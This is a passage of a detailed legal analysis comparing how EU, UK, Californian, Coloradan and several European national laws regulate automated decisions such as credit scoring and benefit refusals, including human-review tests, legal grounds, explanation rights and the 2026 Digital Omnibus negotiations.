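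It is also uncertain how far the judgment extends beyond outside credit agencies. The gap that worried the Court arose because one company held the scoring logic and another refused the applicant. A bank that builds its own model holds the logic and makes the decision, so the argument about gaps is weaker, but the broad meaning of "decision" applies equally. Courts have also applied the idea outside credit. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court soon applied the SCHUFA test to the scoring of job-seekers, and that even before SCHUFA the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had treated fraud scores for platform drivers as automated decisions.

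### Human involvement under the European and British rules

Under WP251, human review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a score to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record the extent and stage of human involvement in their data-protection impact assessment.

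These requirements apply to the review of each case. If a bank officer carefully reads every tenth file, she is involved in a tenth of the decisions. Her work may reveal faults in the system, but it does not change how the bank decided the cases she didn't read.

The United Kingdom has a similar statutory test. Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if it came about with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An officer who relies on a detailed prediction of an applicant's behaviour therefore needs stronger evidence of her own judgement than one who uses software to check an address. Classifying a decision as automated has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now permits more automated decisions.

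The ICO's 2026 guidance requires the human to act before the decision takes effect, but it is a draft for consultation, so a company should check for a final version before relying on the wording. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK left the EU's legal system.

### California's test for a human reviewer

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she meets all three parts of a test:

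- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A loan officer who understands the score and may override it still fails the Californian test for human involvement if she looks only at the score when the file contains other relevant documents. The test is close to the one in WP251, but it is easier to turn into a checklist because an organisation can match each part to a training record, an access log or a written delegation of authority.

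The regulations apply to significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people before using it, let them opt out, and explain on request how the technology worked in their case. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. A business must also assess the risks of using the technology for these decisions.

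Many systems fall outside the rules for reasons unrelated to human review. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only to businesses covered by California's underlying privacy law.

### Colorado's lower threshold

In Colorado, the test is how much the software affected the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect its outcome, for instance through a score, ranking or recommendation, and clerical uses do not count.

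The technology industry group CCIA (2026) objected that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. For example, an officer may read the whole file, disagree with the score when she has reason to, and still be influenced by it. California would treat her as the decision-maker, while Colorado would regulate the score because it contributed to her decision.

Colorado's Act excludes technology used for fraud prevention and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader. The credit bank's automated fraud check could therefore fall outside the Act but still be subject to Article 22 in Europe if a flag alone blocked somebody's loan.

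A company that uses covered technology must give notice beforehand. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. The person can then have inaccurate data corrected and ask for meaningful human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, access to the primary evidence and authority to override the decision, and may not default to the software's output. Companies must keep records for at least three years, and developers must tell their customers about the system's uses and limits.

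Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation he considers curable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

### Colorado's rules and the limit on enforcement

The Colorado attorney general's department spent the autumn of 2026 working out what "materially influence" means. In August it asked for comments on two competing standards, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). One would presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut this presumption with evidence such as a record that the decision-maker reached an independent judgement before seeing the output. The October draft included a similar presumption. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come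 Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores candidates for promotion, where the presumption would apply even if the manager interviewed every candidate and read every file.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that speakers at the 26 October hearing disagreed about this situation. Some wanted the department to examine reliance on the software and the independence of the human review, while others supported the presumption. The two banks with identical refusal rates present the same problem. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable because the company controls the records, but it will also cover some decisions that the software did not change.

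The department adopted the rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company may refuse human review as commercially unreasonable only if it can support the refusal with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the potential harm to the person and the cost of review. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that in late November the rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and filing with the secretary of state. They become final 20 days after publication. The October wording was only a draft, so companies should check the adopted text for the presumption.

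The Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but a court order limits its enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US government joined the case on its side. In the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or taking other enforcement action over violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, which includes Senate Bill 26-189.

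Under that wording, the protection for earlier violations continues after the ruling. xAI has 28 days from final adoption of the rules to file its motion. The deadline is 17 December if the period began on 19 November, and later if adoption becomes final only after publication. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may not file, and the order sets no end date if it doesn't.

The order restrains the attorney general but does not suspend the Act, so its duties still apply to companies from 1 January. Nor does the order affect claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The department has said separately that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, rightly objects that such a statement does not bind future enforcement.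 A company that plans to ignore the Act would be relying on a statement the department can withdraw.

### The four triggers compared

| Law | Trigger | Effect of human review | Decisions covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 GDPR | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | Genuine review takes the final decision outside; a score may still count if the decision-maker draws strongly on it | Any with legal or similarly significant effect | Since May 2018 |
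| UK, Article 22A UK GDPR | "No meaningful human involvement" | Genuine review before the decision takes effect takes it outside | Any with legal or similarly significant effect | In force; check whether the ICO guidance is final |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making | A reviewer who meets the three-part test takes it outside | Listed fields, including lending, housing and employment | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |
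| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Output that "materially influences" the decision | Review alone does not take it outside; the person can request review after an adverse decision | Listed fields, including lending, housing and employment | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement limited by court order |

### One process in four cities

Suppose a company lets flats in Dublin, Manchester, Los Angeles and Denver and is large enough for California's privacy law to apply. Its software scores each applicant from 0 to 100, using the application form and rental history, and recommends refusal below 50. An officer then reads the whole file with the score beside it. She has the training and authority to accept anyone, and she refuses 95% of the applicants the software recommends refusing.

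In Los Angeles, the regulations on automated decisions do not apply because the officer meets the three-part test. Her high rate of agreement might lead a regulator to ask whether she really analyses the files, but agreement alone does not fail the test. Her involvement probably also takes the refusal outside the British rule. In Dublin, the refusal itself is probably not solely automated, but an applicant could argue that the score is a decision because the officer draws strongly on it. The applicant's case would be closer to SCHUFA if the company bought the score from an outside agency. In Denver, the Act applies because the score affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

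The answers change with the officer's method of work.

| How the officer works | Dublin | Manchester | Los Angeles | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends the refusal and no officer is involved | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sees only the score and confirms it in seconds | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reads the file and the score, and follows the score in 95 of 100 recommended refusals | Refusal probably not covered; score disputed | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
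| Records a final decision before seeing the score | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The rules differ most on the third method. A refused applicant in Denver must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for another review, while one in Los Angeles has no such rights under the automated-decision rules. The company could give everyone the Colorado notices, which would be simple to administer but would not supply a legal ground in Dublin if the score counts as a decision there. Adopting the fourth method everywhere would probably avoid all four triggers, but the officer would have to decide every case without the score, and the company would lose most of its reason for having one.

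## Finding a legal ground for full automation and the safeguards it requires

A company that wants its software to refuse people without a human decision needs one of the three grounds in Article 22(2) of the GDPR: necessity for a contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent. Without one, the refusal is unlawful even if the score behind it was accurate, and the company has to involve a person in the decision.

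Full automation needs a ground under Article 22(2) as well as the legal basis that Article 6 requires for any use of personal data. An organisation's "legitimate interests" can be a basis under Article 6 but not a ground under Article 22(2). A bank may be able to rely on its legitimate interests to check an applicant's payment history, but those interests do not entitle it to let software refuse her because of that history.

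### The contract ground

Article 22(2)(a) covers entering into a contract as well as performing one, so a loan application can qualify even if the bank refuses it. The ground does not cover decisions that go beyond the contract. For example, if the bank's software refuses a loan and also bans the applicant from opening an account for five years, the ground does not cover the ban, because the bank does not need it to decide on the loan.

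A bank does not make full automation necessary for a contract by stating in its terms that software makes all decisions. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned the similar contract basis in Article 6, the CJEU required the processing to be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. If courts apply that test strictly to Article 22, the contract ground may cover very little, because bank staff made loan decisions long before software could.

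The WP251 guidelines are slightly more permissive. Under them, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, but a large volume of cases can make human involvement impractical. They give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and may need software to remove the irrelevant ones before anybody reads a shortlist.

On this reading, whether full automation is necessary depends on how much staff time human review would take. Suppose an online lender receives 40,000 applications a month and an officer needs 15 minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours, or about 71 officers working 140 hours each. The lender can plausibly call this unworkable. But if it refuses 30% of applicants, it could approve the others automatically and have officers read only the 12,000 files marked for refusal, which would take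 about 21 officers. The municipal credit bank has a much weaker case, because reading its 600 low-scoring files would take 150 hours, roughly one officer's month. Neither the GDPR nor WP251 sets the amount a company must spend on staff before automation becomes necessary.

### The Digital Omnibus and the word "necessary"

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The online lender would then not have to explain why it could not hire 21 officers. The proposal also replaced the opening of Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with a provision that a decision "may be" solely automated only where one of the three grounds applies.

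EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also opposed making automated decisions easier. The article's new opening would probably have mattered less than the change to the contract ground, since a decision allowed "only where" a condition holds is still forbidden where it doesn't. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they have less reason to do so when the text is framed as a permission.

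WP251 already contradicted the Commission's reading of "necessary". The European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national authorities) and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026.

The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, then changed course twice. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text, from February, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the decision to drop the change and called Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions.

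In April, after considering the joint opinion, the Council's Presidency reintroduced the amendment in a weaker form. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that the prohibition and the right remain and that the three grounds are unchanged from the GDPR. The Commission's idea remains only in recital 38, under which a company relying on a contract would not have to show that full automation was the only way to reach the decision.

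The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), deletes the Commission's "regardless of whether" phrase from the contract ground, as the April note shows. In copies of the draft that have lost their formatting, deleted and added words run together, so the phrase still seems to be there. Under Recital 38 of the same draft, a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A lender would therefore compare one program with another, and no longer with a human officer.

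A Presidency note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to the recital or the article. The cover note to the proposed mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not list Article 22 among the last adjustments.

The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. SCL and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) both summarise its changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. This is consistent with a mandate that changes only a recital and leaves the grounds alone, but it does not show that recital 38 survived. Ireland took over the Presidency in July and reopened at least one other settled point. The May draft had reduced a clause on AI training to a recital, but the clause returned to the articles in September, according to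 European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. Recital 38 therefore needs to be checked in the published mandate before anyone relies on it.

The European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own. The privacy organisation noyb says, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, that most of the centre-right European People's Party has favoured looser rules while centre-left members have defended the existing ones. In *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, Barczentewicz counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament by August and expected negotiations to run into 2027. Until the two institutions agree, the current Article 22 applies and a company cannot use recital 38 as a defence.

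Even if the recital becomes law, it will be weaker than the Commission's amendment, because a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, criticises the Council for shortening the statute and expanding the recitals, since this leaves interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. A lawyer who looked up Article 22 could also find the word "necessary" unchanged and miss the legislature's explanation of it, because recital 38 would not appear in the consolidated GDPR, the version most people consult. European Law Blog makes the same point about the recital on AI training.

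### A law that authorises the decision

The authorising law must come from the EU or a member state, apply to the organisation that makes the decision, and contain suitable safeguards. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, such a law may cover the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. National laws on automated administrative acts are the main examples.

A law that gives an organisation the power to make a decision may not allow it to automate that decision. The municipal credit bank's statute requires it to lend to certain residents, but does not provide for software to refuse the others. An internal policy, however careful, cannot fill this gap because the safeguards have to be in the law. A law that does allow automation can still be incompatible with EU law because of its content. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether Germany's provision on scoring was compatible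 with EU law. The CJEU held that a national law under this ground cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles or lacks a legal basis under Article 6.

Article 22(3) provides rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest a decision, but these rights do not cover decisions made under an authorising law. A person refused under such a law therefore has to look to that law for her safeguards.

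### Explicit consent

To rely on consent, the bank needs an express statement from the applicant agreeing to the automated decision itself. Ticking a box to accept the general terms is not enough. She must also know what she is agreeing to and be free to refuse, which she is not if the bank will consider her application only with her consent. Employers and public authorities have particular difficulty with this ground, because the people they deal with often have too much to lose by refusing.

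The usual remedy is to offer a human decision to anyone who declines the automated one, without a higher price or a much longer wait. This makes the consent more credible, but it weakens any argument that automation is necessary for the contract, since the bank has shown that its staff can do the work. A bank should therefore choose between consent and contractual necessity before it designs the application form. If it names both in the privacy notice in the hope that one will be accepted, it gives a regulator evidence against the contract ground.

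People may also withdraw consent at any time. If an applicant withdraws before the software decides, the bank has to stop and send her file to an officer. An organisation can therefore rely on consent only if it can take individual people out of the automated queue.

### The stricter rule for special-category data

If a decision is based on special-category data, the bank needs more than a contract to automate it fully. Article 22(4) allows such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of those data, or if the use is necessary for a substantial public interest under EU or national law. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases. The bank also still needs one of the three grounds in Article 22(2).

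The bank's question about missed payments can easily trigger this rule. An applicant might write that she had cancer treatment last year, and a language model might extract the dates from her letter and adjust her score. If the software then refuses the loan without human involvement, the decision is based partly on health data, and the loan contract alone cannot justify it. Sending the letter to an officer who genuinely decides takes the refusal outside Article 22, although the bank still needs permission under Article 9 to use the health data. This is a good legal reason to keep the hardship step with a person, even if the software processes letters accurately.

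Data can also be sensitive because of what can be inferred from it. In a Lithuanian case about published declarations of interests, the CJEU held in 2022 that a partner's name can count as special-category data because it may reveal sexual orientation. A lender that never asks about health could therefore be processing health data if its model uses payments to a dialysis clinic. The law is less clear when a model gives weight to a postcode that correlates with ethnic origin, since perhaps nobody tried to infer ethnicity. The lender should test for such correlations because equality law can apply whether or not Article 22(4) does.

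### The British approach

The United Kingdom removed most of these problems by dropping the list of grounds for ordinary data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026. A company may now make a significant decision by software alone if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, and provides the safeguards in Article 22C.

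Two restrictions remain in Article 22B. The first, on special-category data, closely resembles the EU rule. The second prohibits fully automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as crime prevention under which a company need not weigh its interests against the person's. Article 22D lets the government make regulations specifying which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant.

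| Refusal by software alone | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Uses payment history; automation only saves money | Unlawful without explicit consent or an authorising law | Lawful with an ordinary legal basis and safeguards |
| Uses payment history and an illness letter, under the loan contract | Unlawful unless the person explicitly consents or a substantial-public-interest law applies | Much the same |
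| Uses payment history, with freely given explicit consent | Lawful with safeguards | Lawful with safeguards |

The British rule has practical advantages. Companies no longer have to argue about whether automation is "necessary" or collect consent that people give without reading. The same safeguards apply to every significant automated decision, so a refused borrower can know her rights without working out which legal ground the bank chose.

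The drawback is that more of the protection depends on people complaining. Suppose 30 of the credit bank's 600 refused applicants ask for a review. Nobody reads the other 570 files, including those of people who had a good explanation but assumed the decision was final. The same happens in the EU once a bank has a valid contract ground, because the safeguards there also work largely on request. But an EU bank must first justify leaving those files unread, while a British bank can start by assuming it may. Whether this makes outcomes worse depends on how many people know they can object, and a company can raise that number cheaply by putting a review button in the refusal message.

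### Notice

The first safeguard applies before the decision. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, the bank must tell applicants that it makes automated decisions, how the logic works in general terms, and what the consequences may be. It must do so when it collects data from the applicant, or normally within a month if it gets the data from a credit bureau. A link to a long privacy policy rarely tells a borrower much, so the bank does better to put a two-sentence notice beside the "submit" button.

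The Omnibus would relax the duty to inform people in some low-risk relationships, such as between a craftsman and his clients, but the Council's May draft would keep the full duty for organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22.

The company should also tell the applicant in the refusal message that software made the decision and how to ask for an explanation or a review, since advance notice does not tell her what happened in her case. The GDPR does not explicitly require this second notice, but people can hardly use their rights under Article 22(3) without it. British law is more direct, since Article 22C requires the company to give people information about the significant automated decisions it has taken about them.

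### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU explained what a person can demand after an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused CK, an Austrian woman, a ten-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked for the logic behind the assessment under Article 15(1)(h), the part of the right of access that covers automated decisions. An Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough, but the city authority in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the authority's decision in another court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

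The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets the standard. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Telling the woman who was refused an 8,000-euro loan that "your score was too low" would not be enough. A better explanation might say, "Your score was 44 and we lend from 50. Three missed payments in the past year lowered it most. With one missed payment, it would have been 53." She could then check whether she really missed three payments, and she would know to mention the illness that caused them. But such an explanation can mislead if it names only one of several changes that would have helped,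 or if the bank picks the change that sounds least objectionable. The bank should generate the explanation from the model that made the decision, since the Court asked for the principles actually applied.

Companies often answer these requests by invoking trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much she receives. A national rule cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure is fair to both sides in principle, but it is slow, and few people would go through it for a phone contract worth ten euros a month. A company can avoid most such disputes by giving a comparison like the one above, which reveals little about the model's weights.

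Because CK's right is part of the right of access, changes to the rules on access requests affect it too. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have treated requests made for purposes other than data protection as abusive, a restriction that AK Europa also criticised. A bank might then have rejected a request from a borrower who wanted an explanation in order to sue it. According to Lewis Silkin, the October mandate instead requires the organisation to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause damage. That wording should protect an ordinary request to explain a refusal.

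The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch regulator, held a consultation in 2026 on explaining automated decisions, so companies with Dutch customers should look for the resulting guidance.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions made by a human. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system from most of the categories in the Act's Annex III, which include creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer genuinely weighs a score before refusing a loan, the refusal may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant could still ask what part the score played.

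The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly fills the gap that Article 22 leaves. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Omnibus package has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so an organisation should check the date that applies to its system.

### Hearing, review and contest

A person who receives an explanation can respond to it. The right to express a view requires a channel that accepts what she wants to say, including documents, and passes it to somebody who can act on it. A form with a fixed list of complaints may not let her say that she was ill and has recovered. The GDPR does not require the bank to hear her before refusing, although public law may require a public authority to do so. Hearing her early often takes less work, because the officer decides once instead of reopening a closed case.

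Human intervention means that a person with authority to change the result reviews the case again with the applicant's new information. If the reviewer reruns the same software on the same data, the applicant has received a second automated decision. The reviewer should also be able to correct the credit bureau's record in the bank's file, since otherwise the applicant's next application will fail for the same reason.

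The right to contest goes further than the right to be heard, because the bank has to deal with her objection. Suppose she writes that one of the three missed payments belonged to a namesake. The officer should check the record, decide whether the refusal stands, and tell her the outcome and why. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the bank normally has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, and may extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. A month is a long time for someone who needs the money to repair a car, so the bank should set itself a shorter limit and suspend any further consequence of the refusal until the officer answers.

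## Decisions by public authorities

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions made without human review. Public law adds a limit that depends on how much discretion the legislature gave the authority, and this limit applies even if an official signs every decision letter.

Suppose a town must pay a heating allowance of 300 euros a year to any resident with a net income below 1,200 euros a month, and may pay it to others in cases of hardship. Anna earns 1,100 euros. Berta earns 1,260, and wrote in the form's comment box that her boiler failed in January and electric heaters tripled her bill. Most legal systems would let software pay Anna automatically, but they differ on whether it may refuse Berta.

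### Why the line runs at discretion

A legislature often writes "may" when it expects cases it cannot describe in advance. If the town programs its software to refuse everyone above 1,200 euros, it replaces that "may" with a rule the legislature did not make. English lawyers call this fettering a discretion. German courts can likewise set aside a decision because the authority failed to use its discretion. The town may still adopt guidelines, for example that a heating bill above a fifth of income normally counts as hardship, as long as someone can depart from them for a good reason.

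Judicial review also depends on somebody having made the choice. In Anna's case, a court can work out the right answer itself from her income and the statute. In Berta's case, more than one answer may be lawful, so the court examines how the town chose, relying mainly on the town's written reasons. If nobody considered the boiler, the court has no reasoning to review, even if a program writes plausible reasons afterwards.

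Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report a reading of the German rule under which the legislature wanted to confine full automation to cases that computers handle easily and courts can review in full. They also describe older German exceptions that instead relax procedural duties when authorities use automation. Since 1976, an authority issuing decisions with the help of automatic equipment has been able to skip the hearing, and to leave out reasons if the circumstances do not call for them. These exceptions date from a time when computers could not easily collect objections or print individual explanations. That justification no longer holds, and one commentator already calls the exception to giving reasons dead law.

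### Germany's three tests

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". That margin is the latitude courts leave an authority when it applies certain evaluative standards, such as those for marking exams. Most evaluative standards carry no such margin, because German courts normally review their application in full.

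The town would therefore need a provision that allows it to automate the allowance. Software could then pay Anna but could not refuse Berta, because "may" gives the town discretion. The practical solution is to automate payments to applicants below the income limit and send every other application to an official.

Few authorities have used section 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only vehicle registration and broadcasting-fee notices as practical examples. Like section 35a, the broadcasting rule in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* does not allow full automation of decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

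Tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes and a looser test. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, software may decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Guckelberger (2024) points out in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that this leaves the authority to choose whether to automate fully. If the heating allowance fell under the Social Code, the town could pay Anna automatically without a special provision. Berta's comment would be a reason to give her file to an official.

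The looser test works less well for someone who leaves the comment box empty. Nothing in her file would suggest hardship, so the software could refuse her even though nobody had told her that hardship mattered. Asking about hardship directly on the form, as the credit bank asks about missed payments, would largely prevent this.

Tax law gives people a more reliable way to reach an official. A tax return leaves the automatic process if the risk-management system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests this in a special field. The criteria for flagging are confidential, so taxpayers cannot know whether their return will meet them, but anyone can fill in the field. The Social Code and the general Act have no equivalent, which leaves each authority to design its own.

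Section 24(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority that uses automatic systems to consider facts the person states that matter to her case and that the automatic process would not pick up. The Social Code has a similar rule. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer read the duty as limited to facts that could affect the outcome, so the town must consider a broken boiler but may ignore a complaint about the colour of the form. The town would breach the duty if it provided a comment box but nobody read the comments. With software that can read comments, the system misses fewer facts, but the town must still give the boiler its proper weight, and under section 35a only an official can do that.

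Scholars generally regard an automated decision made without the authorisation required by section 35a as unlawful but not void, so it stands until somebody challenges it. A court may disregard the error if it could not have changed the result. If the software decided a matter that called for discretion, the decision is also flawed in substance and may be void.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland had no general law on automated administrative decisions until 2023, although its tax and social insurance authorities already made them in large numbers. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) traces the reform to investigations by the Parliamentary Ombudsman and statements by parliament's Constitutional Law Committee. Both had found serious problems, including uncertainty about which civil servant was liable for an automated decision.

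The new chapter of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act permits automated decisions only when a matter needs no case-by-case consideration or an official has already carried it out. The software must also follow rules that people have written. Finland therefore excludes machine learning from fully automated decisions, even in simple cases.

Under the Finnish rule, software could pay Anna. An official could read Berta's comment, record whether it amounts to hardship and whether the town should pay, and leave the software to calculate the sum and send the letter. The Finnish rule suits the division into components better than the German general test, because one step that needs judgement does not force an official to handle the rest. But the official has to read the comment itself, not just a summary with a suggested answer.

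Sweden is far more permissive. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows authorities to make decisions automatically, with no exclusion for decisions that involve discretion. Mäntylä and colleagues contrast Sweden's minor legislative changes with Finland's detailed rules. Section 28 would let software refuse Berta, but the town would still have to investigate her case and give reasons, so she could challenge a refusal that ignored her boiler. The section contains no safeguards of its own, so an authority that relies on it as its legal ground under the GDPR has to find them elsewhere in Swedish law.

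### Austria's reform of 2026

In Austria, an ordinary statute has required a human official to approve every written administrative decision, even those that a machine produces in bulk. In 1987 the Constitutional Court had already accepted computer-generated decisions, provided that the authority had a "determining influence" on the process that produced them.

On 23 September 2026 the National Council, Austria's lower house of parliament, passed a bill that removes the requirement in suitable cases, as APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* describes the upper house's consent as a formality. Under section 18a of the bill as the government introduced it in June (Parlament Österreich, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*), a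 regulation must first name the types of case that software may decide. Each type must be suitable, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. The authority must test the system beforehand, be able to trace how it works and to intervene, and keep checking that its decisions are lawful.

Every automated decision must carry a notice that software made it. The person then has two weeks to object and, according to Heute, need not give reasons. An objection cancels the decision at once, and the authority may not fully automate the new one. This right is stronger than the one in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, under which a refusal normally stands while somebody reviews it. The drawback is that an objection also cancels whatever the decision granted. If the software granted Berta 200 of the 300 euros, she would lose the 200 by objecting, at least until an official decided again.

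An earlier draft would also have let people opt out of automation at the start of the procedure, according to its explanatory notes, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, but the June bill no longer contains this right. The notes explain that discretion does not in itself rule out automation. An authority might, for example, decide in advance how it will use its discretion in typical cases and program the software accordingly. The notes add that an automated decision without the necessary regulation would never take legal effect, whereas in Germany it would usually remain valid until someone had it set aside.

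The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, told the parliamentary committee that only mass decisions such as uniform grant applications would qualify, not individual building permits, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). But the bill's own test, suitability, is much wider, and a later minister could read it differently. *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, by the digital-rights organisation epicenter.works, accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but objects that section 18a goes well beyond them and takes too little account of how language models differ from rule-based software. The opposition Grüne (2026) complained that nobody in the committee could say which AI systems authorities would use or who would control them.

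The heating allowance is the kind of grant Pröll had in mind. If a regulation listed it, software could pay Anna and probably also use a programmed definition of hardship to refuse Berta. Berta could get a human decision by sending one sentence within two weeks, if she read the letter in time.

### Learning systems in France and Italy

An authority that fixes its criteria in advance can at least show who chose them. This is harder when a system changes its own criteria as it receives new data. The French Constitutional Council addressed this problem in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, which upheld a law allowing authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm.

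The Council gave weight to several safeguards. The authority had to disclose its use of the algorithm and explain the main features on request. It could not use sensitive data or decide an appeal by algorithm alone. The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in her case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

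The French wording is narrower than a ban on machine learning, though lawyers sometimes describe it that way. If the town trained a model on past heating bills, then froze, tested and approved it, the model would not be revising its own rules. The town would still have to explain Berta's result in detail, which may be impossible with a complex model. Finland would not allow the same model to be used in a fully automated decision, no matter how well the town could explain it.

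Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed its rules in a dispute over teachers' postings. A 2015 reform led the education ministry to hire many teachers at once, and software allocated them to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent far from home, while posts they had wanted went to lower-ranked colleagues. The ministry could not satisfactorily explain to them how the program had reached these results.

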